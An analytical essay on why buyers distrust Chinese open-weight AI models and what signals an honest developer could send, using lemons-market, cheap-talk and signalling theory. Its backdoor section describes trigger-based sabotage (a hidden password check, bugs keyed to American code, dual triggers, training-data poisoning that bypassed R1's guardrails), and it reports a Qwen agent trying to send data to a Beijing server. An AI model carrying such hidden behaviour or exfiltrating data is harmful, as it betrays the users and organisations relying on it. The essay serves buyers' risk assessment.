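# Credible signals a foreign AI developer could send to overcome distrust of its country of origin

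## What open weights reveal and what they conceal

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, usually without access to the data used to train it. Most prominent open-weight models are large language models, which generate text and computer code. Chinese companies release many of the strongest. *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, judged that Chinese models seemed to have caught up with their global counterparts or even pulled ahead. Some potential users reject these models because of the developer's country, without having observed anything wrong with them. This origin-based distrust affects an honest developer as much as a saboteur, who deliberately builds hidden behaviour into a model, because their releases look alike from outside.

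An honest developer in this position needs a signal, meaning an action that buyers can observe and that a saboteur would find too expensive or risky to copy. "Buyer" here means any firm, agency or regulator that decides whether to adopt a model, even a free one. Most of the cases involve Chinese developers, but the problem is general. For example, a European ministry that distrusts Washington has the same problem with an American model.

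### How a model is made and what a release contains

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and computes which words are likely to come next. The weights are the numbers inside that function. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* compares them to billions or trillions of dials, which an algorithm adjusts during training. Kimi K3, a model the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights.

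Developers train a model in two main stages. In pretraining, they run an enormous quantity of text through it, including web pages, books and program code, and after each batch the algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to improve the model's predictions. The model learns English and programming languages from these examples rather than from rules written by programmers. The resulting base model can continue a passage fluently but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training turns it into an assistant by adjusting the same weights, using a much smaller body of material, such as sample conversations with good answers, and tasks on which better responses earn a higher score. The final weights are a single set of numbers, with no record of which documents or rewards changed which numbers.

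A typical open-weight release contains the weights, a description of the model's architecture (how its computations are arranged), the software needed to run it, and a licence. Many developers add a technical report with test results and a general account of the training. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission on China, Luong (2026) observes that most Chinese labs publish source code as well as weights. That code may only run the model, though. Most releases omit the code used to train it, as well as the training data, the filters and mixing proportions applied to that data, and the checkpoints (saved states of the model from partway through training). A fully open model comes with all of these.

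Alibaba withheld the base versions of two models in its Qwen 3 family, so outsiders could study those models only after post-training. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on the fully open OLMo models, pointed out the omission in *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models*, a May 2025 post in the newsletter Interconnects.

Even so, a buyer who holds the weights can learn a good deal. It can ask the model any question as often as it likes without the developer knowing, examine the internal computations, retrain the model for its own purposes, and keep one version unchanged for years. Customers of a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude, reach it only through the company's servers and can do much less of this. A downloaded Chinese model is therefore easier to inspect than a closed American one, though the buyer still lacks the model's history.

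### Three fears that are often confused

Public debate about foreign models tends to run together worries about data, about politics and about sabotage, although each calls for a different remedy.

Users of a foreign company's website or phone app have reason to worry that the company, and through it a foreign state, will read what they type. In 2025 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party concluded that DeepSeek's website and app gave foreign intelligence a direct channel to Americans' private data, according to CyberScoop. Running the weights on one's own machines ends that exposure, because the weights are a file of numbers with no connection to their maker. Airbnb, for instance, runs customised Qwen models for customer support on US-based providers' infrastructure, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

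This remedy is complete only if the model does nothing but return text. An AI agent that can run commands and reach the internet can send data out from a local machine if the operator leaves the network open. One of Alibaba's Qwen models tried to upload data to a server in Beijing, which led many people to wonder about sabotage. *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026), an analysis by the security firm Check Point, gives the two competing explanations in its title. Whichever is right, an operator can prevent such uploads by blocking outgoing connections.

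Political slant shows up in a model's answers, so a buyer can look for it by asking questions. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026) assessed systems from seven leading Chinese developers and found that their ideological alignment with the Communist Party deepened with each new model. A year earlier, Lambert described a more mixed picture, drawing on SpeechMap, a project that sends sensitive prompts to many models and records which prompts they refuse. Chinese models evaded many requests about China, but a DeepSeek model appeared among the most permissive on American political speech. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne 2026) treats systematic ideological bias as the least concerning way of subverting a model, because standard evaluations detect it fairly easily.

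Deliberately hidden behaviour is harder to deal with. A sabotaged model performs well on everything the buyer tries and badly on occasions the saboteur has chosen. Running the model locally does not remove the behaviour, because it is in the weights, and ordinary questioning is unlikely to reveal it.

### Backdoors and triggers

A backdoor is behaviour that someone deliberately trains into a model and that stays dormant until a particular input, the trigger, appears. Suppose a company uses a model to write the password check for its login page. A saboteur has trained the model on examples in which the request contains the comment "project heron" and the answer is a function that accepts one fixed password for every account. The model has learned to add the fixed password when the comment appears and to write sound code otherwise, so a tester who never includes the comment will see nothing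 wrong.

A competent saboteur would choose a subtler method. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a coding agent that inserts exploitable bugs only when it detects signs of American software, such as naming styles peculiar to federal contractors, and does so rarely enough that the error rate looks normal for machine-written code. The design could also require two triggers at once, so that nothing happens in laboratory tests where only one is present. They also discuss a "secret loyalty", which needs no trigger because the model itself schemes on someone's behalf, though they judge that current models lack the capabilities for it.

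Banerjee and Aarne describe a scenario in which Chinese intelligence officers plant poisoned data where an American company will collect it for pretraining. They regard pretraining and post-training data as the main points of attack. A developer sabotaging its own model would find this easier, since it controls both stages and has no filters to evade. But even an honest developer's model may be compromised, because outsiders can corrupt its training data. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and that the text later let users bypass the model's safety guardrails.

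Having the weights does not let a reviewer rule out a backdoor either. Conventional software consists of instructions, so a reviewer reading the login code would have a fair chance of spotting a line that accepts a fixed password. In a model, whatever links "project heron" to the bad function is spread over many weights that also serve other purposes. According to Banerjee and Aarne, poisoned training data leaves no obvious traces in the finished system. Researchers have methods for probing a model's internals, but none can certify that a large model is free of backdoors.

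Finding the trigger by trial and error is hard because there are so many possibilities. Even if a buyer knew that the trigger was a string of exactly eight characters, each a lowercase letter or a digit, there would be 36^8, or about 2.8 trillion, strings to try, which would take about 89 years at a thousand tests a second. Real buyers know much less. The trigger might be a date, a style of coding or a combination of several things. The tester would also have to recognise the bad output, which is difficult when it is a subtle bug of a kind that clean models also produce. A failed search therefore makes a backdoor only somewhat less likely.

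### Lambert's argument about training data

Lambert argued in a May 2025 post that people greatly underestimated how many Western companies could not use Qwen or DeepSeek models because they came from China. These included companies that planned to run the models on their own premises and whose staff understood that weights cannot send data back to their creators. He described the main worry as the indirect influence of Chinese values on Western business systems, and his technical example was generated code with security holes. He knew of no evidence of tampering and thought the models of the time were very likely safe. But the companies had no proof of this, and he saw "no way, without releasing the training data," for Chinese developers to convince them fully. Many people also expected the risk to grow as AI became more important to geopolitics. Lambert thought it could make sense for a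 large IT department to refuse the models when it could not eliminate the risk and the risk might get worse.

Lambert's evidence on how often companies refused Chinese models was, he admitted, hearsay from someone close to the industry. He also acknowledged a bias, since OLMo stands to gain when companies avoid its Chinese rivals. Some large American companies have since adopted Chinese models, but his main argument does not depend on how often companies refused. A backdoor enters through training, so a buyer who cannot see what went into training cannot directly rule one out. Lambert claims that the data is necessary for full conviction, which leaves open whether it would be enough. A published dataset does not by itself show that the developer trained the released weights on that dataset and nothing else. A buyer that will tolerate some risk might also settle for weaker evidence.

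### Who acts on origin, and how

The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report, *Beijing's AI Playbook*, on 20 November 2026, after a seven-month investigation of American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. Its case studies are Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool. The chairmen's foreword compares the models with network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Mostly small and rural carriers bought that equipment, because it was affordable and worked, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen consider models harder to trace than equipment because anyone can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product. Anysphere, for example, built its Composer 2 model on a base model from Moonshot AI. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the report,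 the public learned of this only after an independent developer identified the base model.

Four of the report's five findings concern how widely the models have spread, why companies choose them, how far Chinese developers relied on capabilities extracted from American models, and Beijing's aim of building dependence. The fifth is that the risks are increasing, and that the models' behaviour and security properties "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". This comes close to the fear of backdoors, but it concerns the limits of testing. The committees cite research on insecure code from Chinese models, and *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* (Arghire, 2026) describes a similar result for Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, but a difference in code quality does not establish intent. The committees do not state in any of the five findings that a developer planted a backdoor in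 a named model. Their concern starts from the developers' legal position, and *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) refers to growing dependence on models from entities under Chinese jurisdiction.

The report makes 12 nonbinding recommendations. According to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), they include a standard for where models come from, an AI "bill of materials", systematic evaluation of Chinese models, and a ban on using those models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

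The rules that Congress and federal agencies have adopted are narrower, and most single out DeepSeek. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, reproduced by AGORA, requires the Pentagon to remove from its systems any AI developed by DeepSeek or by High Flyer, the investment firm behind it, and forbids contractors to use such AI in performing defence contracts. For other Chinese developers, the Secretary of Defense need only consider issuing guidance to exclude models that the Secretary determines to be a national security risk. If the Secretary issues that guidance, the prohibition on contractors covers those models too. Another section of the act provides for the removal of DeepSeek from the intelligence agencies' systems, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization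 Act* (2026).

The Department of Homeland Security then barred civilian agencies from buying covered DeepSeek technology and told them to remove what they had. The order dates from July 2026 and became public on 19 October, according to TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China*. EconoTimes' *DHS Orders DeepSeek Removal From Federal Civilian Agency Systems* (2026) reports that the stated reason was the risk to sensitive information, which is a concern about data rather than a finding of sabotage.

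Alibaba and Baidu face a different restriction. Tech Times' *Pentagon Bans Alibaba, Baidu, BYD From Defense Contracts June 30* (2026) reported that both were on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, with a ban on direct defence contracts from 30 June 2026. Alibaba denied military ties and threatened legal action. The effect of a contracting ban is less obvious for free weights than for equipment, because a user can download the weights without a contract. However, Section 1532 allows the Secretary to consider excluding a company's models on several grounds, including its presence on that list and its domicile in China.

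The General Services Administration, which handles much of the federal government's purchasing, has written AI rules that apply to countries other than China. Its first draft, in March 2026, would have prohibited AI components from any non-US entity. The June revision replaced the prohibition with a duty to "maximize" the use of models from US-incorporated companies. It allowed incidental foreign components, including open-source ones, if they introduced no security or foreign-control risk (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). According to Robles's *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (2026), the final language would take effect on 19 October, with some changes that industry groups had requested.

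Neither the committees' findings nor these rules show that any particular model is sabotaged. The prohibitions depend on who made the model, so evidence from the developer does little to lift them. Waivers under Section 1532 depend on the user's purpose, such as research, security testing or a mission-critical function. Even a DeepSeek model with flawless proof of clean training would need a waiver to run on a Pentagon system. Proof can matter more where an official exercises judgement, for example when the Secretary decides whether another Chinese developer's models pose a risk. It can matter most with private companies, which these rules leave free to choose any model they trust outside their government work.

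## The market for lemons applied to free AI models

If buyers cannot tell honest developers from saboteurs, the whole market may suffer. George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), a paper about used cars, is the standard account of how hidden quality can destroy a market. When Akerlof shared the 2001 Nobel prize in economics, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001) called the paper probably the most important single contribution to its field.

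### Akerlof's used cars

"Lemon" is American slang for a bad car. After driving a new car for a while, its owner has a good idea whether it is a lemon, but a second-hand buyer cannot tell. Good used cars and lemons therefore sell at the same price, which depends on the average quality of the cars on offer. That price suits the owner of a lemon, but the owner of a good car would do better to keep it. As good cars leave the market, the average quality falls, buyers lower their offers, and the owners of the next-best cars drop out too.

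Akerlof showed that this can go on until nobody trades. In his example, restated in dollars, the cars' values to their owners are spread evenly between $0 and $2,000, and each car is worth 50% more to a buyer, so every car could be sold at a price that benefits both sides. At a price of $2,000, all the owners would sell, but the average car would be worth $1,000 to its owner and $1,500 to a buyer, so no buyer would pay $2,000. At $1,500, owners whose cars are worth more than that withdraw. The average value to owners falls to $750, and buyers would pay only $1,125. At $1,125, more owners withdraw, and buyers would pay about $844. At any price p, the cars on offer are worth an average of p/2 to their owners and 3p/4 to buyers, which is always less than p.

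This happens because sellers know more than buyers, not just because some cars are bad. Akerlof compared this market with one that has the same cars but where sellers know no more than buyers. Those sellers also judge their cars by the average, and if buyers have enough money, every car is sold, for an average gain of $500. That gain disappears when sellers are informed. Akerlof concluded that the cost of dishonesty includes both what cheated customers lose and the honest business it drives out.

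### The point at which a buyer should refuse

A similar calculation applies to a company choosing an AI model. Let v be what the company gains from a clean model compared with its next best choice, and L what it loses if the model turns out to be sabotaged. Let q be the share of such models that the company believes are sabotaged. (Akerlof used q for the share of good cars.) Adopting the model brings an expected gain of (1 − q)v and an expected loss of qL, so the company should adopt only if

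q < v/(v + L).

L is an average over everything that might follow, including the possibility that the trigger never appears in this company's work.

Suppose a bank wants a model to write payment software and a retailer wants one to summarise product reviews. Each would gain $1 million from a clean model. A backdoor would cost the bank $500 million, so it should adopt the model only if the chance of sabotage is below 1/501, or about 0.2%. The retailer would lose $2 million, so its threshold is 1/3, or about 33%. If both believe that 1% of these models are sabotaged, the retailer can expect to gain about $970,000 by adopting one, while the bank can expect to lose about $4 million, even though they trust the developer equally. A bank that could not survive a $500 million loss would set a still lower threshold, because this calculation uses average outcomes and gives no extra weight to ruin.

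The bank might change its mind without trusting the developer any more. If the gain rose to $10 million, its threshold would rise to about 2%. Checking the model's code and restricting its access to other systems would have the same effect if they cut the possible loss to $50 million.

A buyer with little other information may base q on the developer's country. Akerlof discussed a similar shortcut in hiring, where employers who cannot judge individual applicants judge them by race. He argued that refusing to hire a whole group may maximise profit, and that better schooling then mostly benefits the group, by raising its average quality, rather than the individual. A Chinese developer that takes great care over its training data is in the same position. Its care slightly improves the reputation of all Chinese models, including any saboteur's, so it has little reason to take such care unless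 buyers can distinguish it from other Chinese developers.

### Where the comparison strains

In Akerlof's market, low prices push good sellers out. Downloadable weights are usually free, so a distrustful buyer cannot bargain for a lower price and refuses the model instead. These refusals hurt an honest developer only by reducing its other income. DeepSeek earned about $70 million in the first seven months of 2026, with a gross margin of 82.9% on selling access to models on its own servers, according to figures from The Information summarised in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026). Moonshot was asking for up to 30% of what Microsoft, Amazon and Google would earn from hosting Kimi K3.

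A developer can benefit from releasing a model for free even when many foreign buyers refuse to use it. Three days after unveiling K3, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions because it had run out of computing capacity, and Scientific American suggested that releasing the weights could spread the model far beyond the company's own machines. Luong describes a loop in which wide use leads to improvements, which lead to wider use, a benefit the owner of a good used car doesn't get from selling it too cheaply.

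Buyers can also test most of what they care about. A company can try a model on its own coding tasks before relying on it, and will soon find out if it is weak. The exception is the absence of sabotage, which buyers cannot verify. Here they are worse off than someone who buys a bad used car, because the driver eventually discovers the fault, while a company may use a sabotaged model for years without noticing. Economists call a product a "credence good" if buyers cannot judge its quality even after using it, so satisfied customers are weak evidence that it is sound.

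The sellers also differ. Akerlof's owners of lemons want money, whereas a saboteur working for a government may want access to foreign systems and keep releasing models at a loss. If outsiders have poisoned a developer's training data, the developer does not know that its own product is bad.

### From reluctance to wide use

If distrust were destroying this market, foreign use of Chinese models should have shrunk, which seemed possible in 2025. Lambert wrote in Interconnects that many cloud companies had raced to host the models but far fewer customers than expected were building on them. His case for releasing training data began from this reluctance. US companies also made little use of Chinese models on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers send work to many different models. In the first half of 2025, Chinese models handled only 4.5% of US companies' tokens (the fragments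 of words that models read and write) there, according to a CNBC report quoted by Human Progress.

The share then rose steeply. According to the same CNBC report, it stayed above 30% every week from 8 February 2026 and peaked at 46%. Bloomberg later put it at roughly 60%, according to eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter*. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that six of the nine most-used models among OpenRouter's customers worldwide were Chinese in the week to 22 November 2026, up from one a year earlier. Those six handled 111 trillion of 210 trillion tokens. Two DeepSeek models alone handled about 80 trillion, although DeepSeek is the developer that US federal rules single out. Hugging Face (2026) reports that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads over a year on its site, the main one for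 sharing open models.

Several American companies have gone beyond experiments. Quartz (2026) reported that Lindy, a start-up that makes AI assistants, switched all its Claude work to DeepSeek in June 2026, and that its chief executive expected to save millions of dollars within months. Thomson Reuters built a document-review model on Qwen to do work that Claude had done. The legal technology company Harvey trained its Tenet model on top of Kimi K3.

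These numbers overstate the change in some respects. As Yicai Global notes, OpenRouter's figures exclude developers' own services, the large cloud platforms and models that companies run themselves. Counting tokens also gives cheap models more weight than counting spending would. Nolan cites data from Ramp, which tracks its business customers' spending. In July 2026, 6.1% of the customers that bought AI paid for platforms offering open and Chinese models, up from 4.5% in January, while 43.5% paid Anthropic and 39.7% paid OpenAI. Ramp's economist saw no sign yet that the open models had reduced spending on either company. Ramp's data would not include a company that downloads the weights free and runs them on machines it already owns.

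Even so, the market has grown rather than collapsing, though this doesn't show that buyers have stopped worrying about sabotage. Chinese models typically cost about a fifth as much as foreign ones, according to a Chinese ranking group cited by The Wire China in November 2025, and they have become more capable since. Both make adoption more attractive, so a company could adopt a Chinese model in 2026 despite having the same suspicions that led it to refuse one in 2025.

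On 26 October 2026, the Canadian developer Cohere, a competitor of Alibaba, announced that Alibaba's Qwen model had tried to upload data to a Beijing server during a security test (AsiaOne, *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test*, 2026). This gave buyers a new reason for suspicion. Chinese models' share of OpenRouter's tokens still rose, from about 48% in mid-September (Yicai Global, *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter*, 2026) to about 53% by late November. Most of that traffic went to DeepSeek, so Alibaba may still have lost customers, but on this platform the announcement did not drive users away from Chinese models in general.

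### Whether buyers divide by what they could lose

The threshold implies that the market would divide more than collapse, with buyers adopting the models if they have little to lose and holding back if they have a great deal to lose. Nathan Benaich, an AI investor, described roughly this pattern to The Wire China. He said that Chinese origin mattered most in government and high-stakes business uses, where customers worried about what had gone into a model's training and whether it might behave in unwanted ways. In July 2026, Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* described businesses using cheaper models for routine coding, summaries and customer service while keeping premium ones for their hardest problems.

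However, hard problems are often also the ones where mistakes do the most harm, and a company that gives them to Claude may simply think Claude is better. We can't separate ability from trust using the usage figures, because they don't include comparisons between tasks of similar difficulty but different stakes, or between Chinese models and equally capable open models from elsewhere.

Some of the evidence also does not fit the pattern. Quartz reported that LaunchLemonade, a platform for AI agents in regulated industries, found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, had joined Claude and ChatGPT among its five most-used models. Harvey and Thomson Reuters serve lawyers, for whom a planted error could be expensive. A firm whose staff check every document may have less to lose than one would expect from its industry, but nobody has published the figures needed to calculate its threshold.

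A July 2025 survey by Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models, suggests that many users were not thinking about backdoors at all. It found that up to 82% of users were open to Chinese models if the servers were outside China, according to The Wire China. Hosting a model outside China protects the user's data but leaves any backdoor in place. By 2026, many start-ups were using Chinese models through paid hosts to keep user data in the United States, as Michigan Public's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026) reported. These users' main objection may have been to sending data to China, which ordinary hosting elsewhere could address.

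### Why some developers have closed their best models

Some Chinese developers have stopped releasing the weights of their strongest models, which may look like the good sellers leaving the market in Akerlof's model. In April 2026 Alibaba offered Qwen3.6-Plus only through its own cloud, and Z.ai kept GLM-5-Turbo closed. On 16 November Alibaba launched its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, without open weights, unlike earlier Qwen flagships (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). Developers pay $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens. Alibaba promised smaller versions of the series soon, and Deccan Chronicle's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026) implies that their weights would be open.

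ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* attributes the change to the companies' need for money. Chips are expensive, and Chinese developers have far less funding than their American rivals. Gulf investors, for example, had put about $100 million into MiniMax and Z.ai, compared with roughly $15 billion into Anthropic and OpenAI. A developer that keeps its weights closed does not have to compete with other companies hosting the same model.

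Foreign distrust does not explain these decisions to close models well. A customer who is wary of a Chinese developer has more reason to avoid its servers than its weights, so closing a model makes it harder to sell to such customers. Lambert recalled working at companies that avoided Chinese hosted services because they could not complete the necessary legal and compliance checks, and ChinaTalk notes that smaller open models help Chinese companies sell abroad. The timing also fits poorly. Cohere's announcement came three weeks before the launch of Qwen4-Max, but Alibaba had already closed strong models in April. Nor has every developer closed its best model. Moonshot released the weights of its flagship, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

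Even if developers close their models for commercial reasons, buyers could be left with a worse selection. Honest developers that needed revenue would stop releasing weights, while a saboteur that wanted its model in as many foreign systems as possible would continue. The share of sabotaged models among those still free to download would rise, although no developer had become less honest. There is no evidence that this has happened, but a small rise would be enough to change the decision of a buyer with a threshold of 0.2%.

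## When a signal separates honest developers from saboteurs

To win over the bank whose threshold is 0.2%, an honest developer has to change what the bank believes about its model. The easiest way to try is to promise publicly that the model contains no backdoor, but a saboteur can make the same promise just as easily.

### Promises that cost nothing

Economists call such statements cheap talk. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) shows that they can still carry information if the speaker has no reason to lie. Its example is a worker, Sally, and an employer with one demanding job and one undemanding one. If Sally would enjoy the demanding job only when she was good at it, the employer can believe what she says about her ability. If she wants that job regardless of her ability, perhaps because it pays better, she will say she is good at it either way, and the employer learns nothing. AI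 developers are in the second situation, because honest developers and saboteurs both want buyers to think their models are free of sabotage.

*Does Cheap Talk Affect Market Outcomes?* (2019) examined eBay sellers who promised in 2005 and 2006 to give money to charity. Buyers could verify only some of these promises. Sellers who made unverifiable promises had lower quality ratings than those who made verifiable donations, and their listings were less likely to sell. The effect on sales was concentrated in the months after Hurricane Katrina, when charity listings of both kinds multiplied. Buyers seem to have avoided unverifiable promises when they had verifiable ones to choose instead. An AI developer's bare promise might likewise look worse once its rivals offer evidence that buyers can check.

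### When silence is bad news

When buyers can check a seller's claims, they may also learn from what the seller leaves out. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines someone selling closed boxes that can each hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in each box, can print the number on the label for free, and cannot lie about it because buyers will count. If a box is labeled "at least six", buyers should conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". If there is no label, they should assume the box is empty. The seller therefore does best to disclose the exact number, even when it is low. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman facing a buyer who assumes the worst about anything left out.

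Grossman's argument that a seller who withholds information has something to hide applies only when disclosure would not harm an honest seller. Publishing training data can give competitors years of work. Most developers withhold theirs, so silence does little to distinguish a saboteur from a firm protecting its business. Buyers also cannot count a model's backdoors the way they can count the apples in a box. Grossman's buyers know that the seller knows what is in the box, whereas an honest developer may not know whether outsiders have poisoned its data.

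Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only some of the salesman's information. The salesman then shows the most favourable items, and a sensible buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst item shown. A buyer who reads ten reassuring test results in a technical report should therefore ask how many tests the developer ran.

Grossman suggests that a warranty can replace disclosure where buyers cannot verify quality at all. Buyers can't easily judge how well a car is built, but anyone can see whether it breaks down, and badly built cars break down more often. A warranty against breakdowns therefore costs the seller of a bad car more. For an AI model, the equivalent of a breakdown is the discovery of a backdoor, which may never happen.

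### Spence's job applicants

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked how good workers could distinguish themselves when an employer cannot observe their ability. In his example, some workers have a productivity of 1 and others 2. Education does not make anyone more productive, but y units of it cost the less productive workers y and the more productive workers only y/2, counting effort as well as money.

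Suppose the employer pays 2 to workers with at least y\* units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker who gets the education ends up with 2 − y\*, so she won't get it if y\* is more than 1. A more productive worker ends up with 2 − y\*/2, which is more than 1 as long as y\* is less than 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups, and the employer's belief that educated workers are more productive is correct.

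This works only because education costs the less productive workers more. If it cost everyone the same, either both groups would find it worthwhile or neither would. Employers could still end up rewarding a diploma that gave them no information. If half the workers are of each kind, an employer might pay 1.5 to those with a diploma and 1 to those without. Everyone would then get the diploma if it cost less than 0.5, and the employer would learn nothing from it. Economists call this pooling. A safety certificate that saboteurs could obtain as easily as honest developers would likewise fail to distinguish between them.

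Spence distinguishes signals, which people can choose to send, from "indices", which they cannot change, such as nationality. Employers who judge two groups separately might require 1.1 units of education from one and 1.9 from the other, even if the groups are equally able. Both requirements sort workers correctly, so employers would never learn from experience that the higher one is unnecessary. After paying for their education, the more productive workers would keep 1.45 in the first group and 1.05 in the second. Buyers could similarly get used to demanding far more evidence from Chinese developers than from American ones. If these demands drove some developers out of a market, buyers there would have no experience with them that could correct their beliefs.

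In Spence's job-market signaling model, employers eventually learn how productive each worker is and correct their mistakes. Buyers of AI models may never discover a backdoor, so they have to work out how difficult or risky each signal would be for a saboteur to send.

### How likely exposure must be

In Spence's example, both kinds of worker gain the same amount, 1, from being seen as productive. A saboteur may gain much more from buyers' trust than an honest developer does, so whether a signal separates them depends on its cost to each relative to what each gains from being trusted.

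Let B_S be the saboteur's gain if buyers trust its model, and c the cost of sending the signal. Let p be the detection probability, meaning the chance that someone exposes the sabotage once the developer has sent the signal. Exposure wipes out the gain and costs the saboteur a further F, which could include fines and lost business. On average, a saboteur that sends the signal can expect

(1 − p)B_S − pF − c.

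Assume for now that it gets nothing if it doesn't send the signal. Sending is then a bad bet whenever this amount is below zero, which means that the signal deters the saboteur if

p > (B_S − c)/(B_S + F).

Suppose that B_S is $100 million, F is $50 million and c is $10 million. The detection probability must exceed 90/150, or 0.6. At 0.5 the saboteur would expect to gain $15 million, and at 0.7 it would expect to lose $15 million.

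An honest developer risks a false alarm, which is a finding of sabotage against a clean model. Suppose it gains B_H = $30 million from buyers' trust, faces the same c and F, and has a 5% chance of a false alarm. Its expected payoff is 0.95 × 30 − 0.05 × 50 − 10, or $16 million, so the signal is worth sending. It is worth sending at any false-alarm rate below 25%.

Both developers pay the same price to send the signal, but the risk of exposure makes the total expected cost much higher for the saboteur. At a detection probability of 0.6, the signal costs the saboteur $100 million on average, as much as it hoped to gain, while it costs the honest developer $14 million, less than half of its gain.

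Raising F is a better way to strengthen the signal than raising its cost, c. If F rose to $200 million while c stayed at $10 million, the required detection probability would fall from 0.6 to 0.3, and the honest developer would keep $8.5 million. If c rose to $25 million instead, the required probability would fall only to 0.5, and the honest developer would keep $1 million. One way to raise F is for the developer to post a bond that it forfeits if someone exposes sabotage.

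In practice, a saboteur can profit without sending the signal, since many companies already use Chinese models without asking for proof. Suppose it could gain $40 million from such companies without the signal, compared with $100 million if it sent the signal and escaped exposure. A detection probability above one third would then deter it from sending the signal. But it would still sabotage buyers who don't ask for the signal, so only those who insist on it would be protected. Deterrence is harder if a government orders a company to plant a backdoor. If refusing would cost the company $30 million, the detection probability would have to exceed 0.8 to make refusing the better choice.

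Exposure can also come too late, because a saboteur that has already stolen secrets through its backdoor keeps them. If those secrets were worth the full $100 million, the saboteur would come out $40 million ahead even if exposure were certain, because c and F total only $60 million. With these numbers, a signal deters sabotage only if it leads to detection before the saboteur has got most of what it wanted.

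### Expense without exposure

Spending a lot of money doesn't show that a developer is sincere if the spending does nothing to help anyone find sabotage. In that case p is zero, and the signal deters the saboteur only if it costs more than $100 million. The honest developer would never pay that, because it has only $30 million to gain. If the signal costs between $30 million and $100 million, only the saboteur would find it worth sending, so buyers should treat it as a warning. A saboteur with a government's backing might pay even more than $100 million.

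Spending that brings other benefits is even less informative. Spence noted that if education raised productivity enough to justify its cost, everyone would invest heavily in it and it might stop working as a signal. If an AI developer's $10 million signal also brought $15 million worth of publicity, sending it would be profitable in itself, and the required detection probability would rise from 0.6 to 0.7.

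*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses a similar problem between states, which is how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. An aggressive state might gain so much from such AI that it would make sacrifices to reassure others now and wait for its chance. It would therefore be hard to distinguish an aggressive state from a restrained one by sacrifices that only convey information.

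A saboteur could also wait, releasing clean models until banks and government agencies depended on them. If its potential gain grew from $100 million to $1 billion while c and F stayed the same, the required detection probability would rise from 0.6 to about 0.94. A signal strong enough for a little-known model might therefore be too weak for a widely used one.

Patell and Guest also point out that a state's intentions can change when new people take power or the same people change their minds. Open weights reduce this problem. A downloaded model stays the same whatever happens to its developer, so good evidence about it remains valid, though it is much weaker evidence about the developer's next release.

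### What the buyer should conclude

We have assumed so far that all saboteurs have the same to lose and gain from sending a given signal, so either all of them would send it or none would. Real saboteurs would differ in their resources and in what they had to lose, and most signals would deter only some of them. A buyer then needs to know how much more likely honest developers are than saboteurs to send the signal.

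Suppose a buyer initially believes that 2% of developers are saboteurs, and that 90% of honest developers and 50% of saboteurs send a certain signal. Out of 10,000 developers, 100 of the 200 saboteurs and 8,820 of the 9,800 honest developers would send it. About 1.1% of those 8,920 senders would be saboteurs. The signal would screen out half of the saboteurs, but the bank should still refuse, because 1.1% is above its threshold of 0.2%.

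This calculation is an application of Bayes' rule, which is simplest to use with odds:

odds of sabotage after the signal = odds before × (share of saboteurs that send it ÷ share of honest developers that send it).

A signal can lower the chance that a developer is a saboteur from 2% (odds of 1 to 49) to 0.2% (odds of 1 to 499) only if saboteurs are at most about a tenth as likely as honest developers to send it. If 90% of honest developers send it, no more than about 9% of saboteurs can.

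Two weaker signals might achieve the same result together. If honest developers were a little over three times as likely as saboteurs to send each one, and the signals were independent, honest developers would be about ten times as likely to send both. The signals often won't be independent, because a saboteur that can fake one kind of evidence may have the skill and money to fake another.

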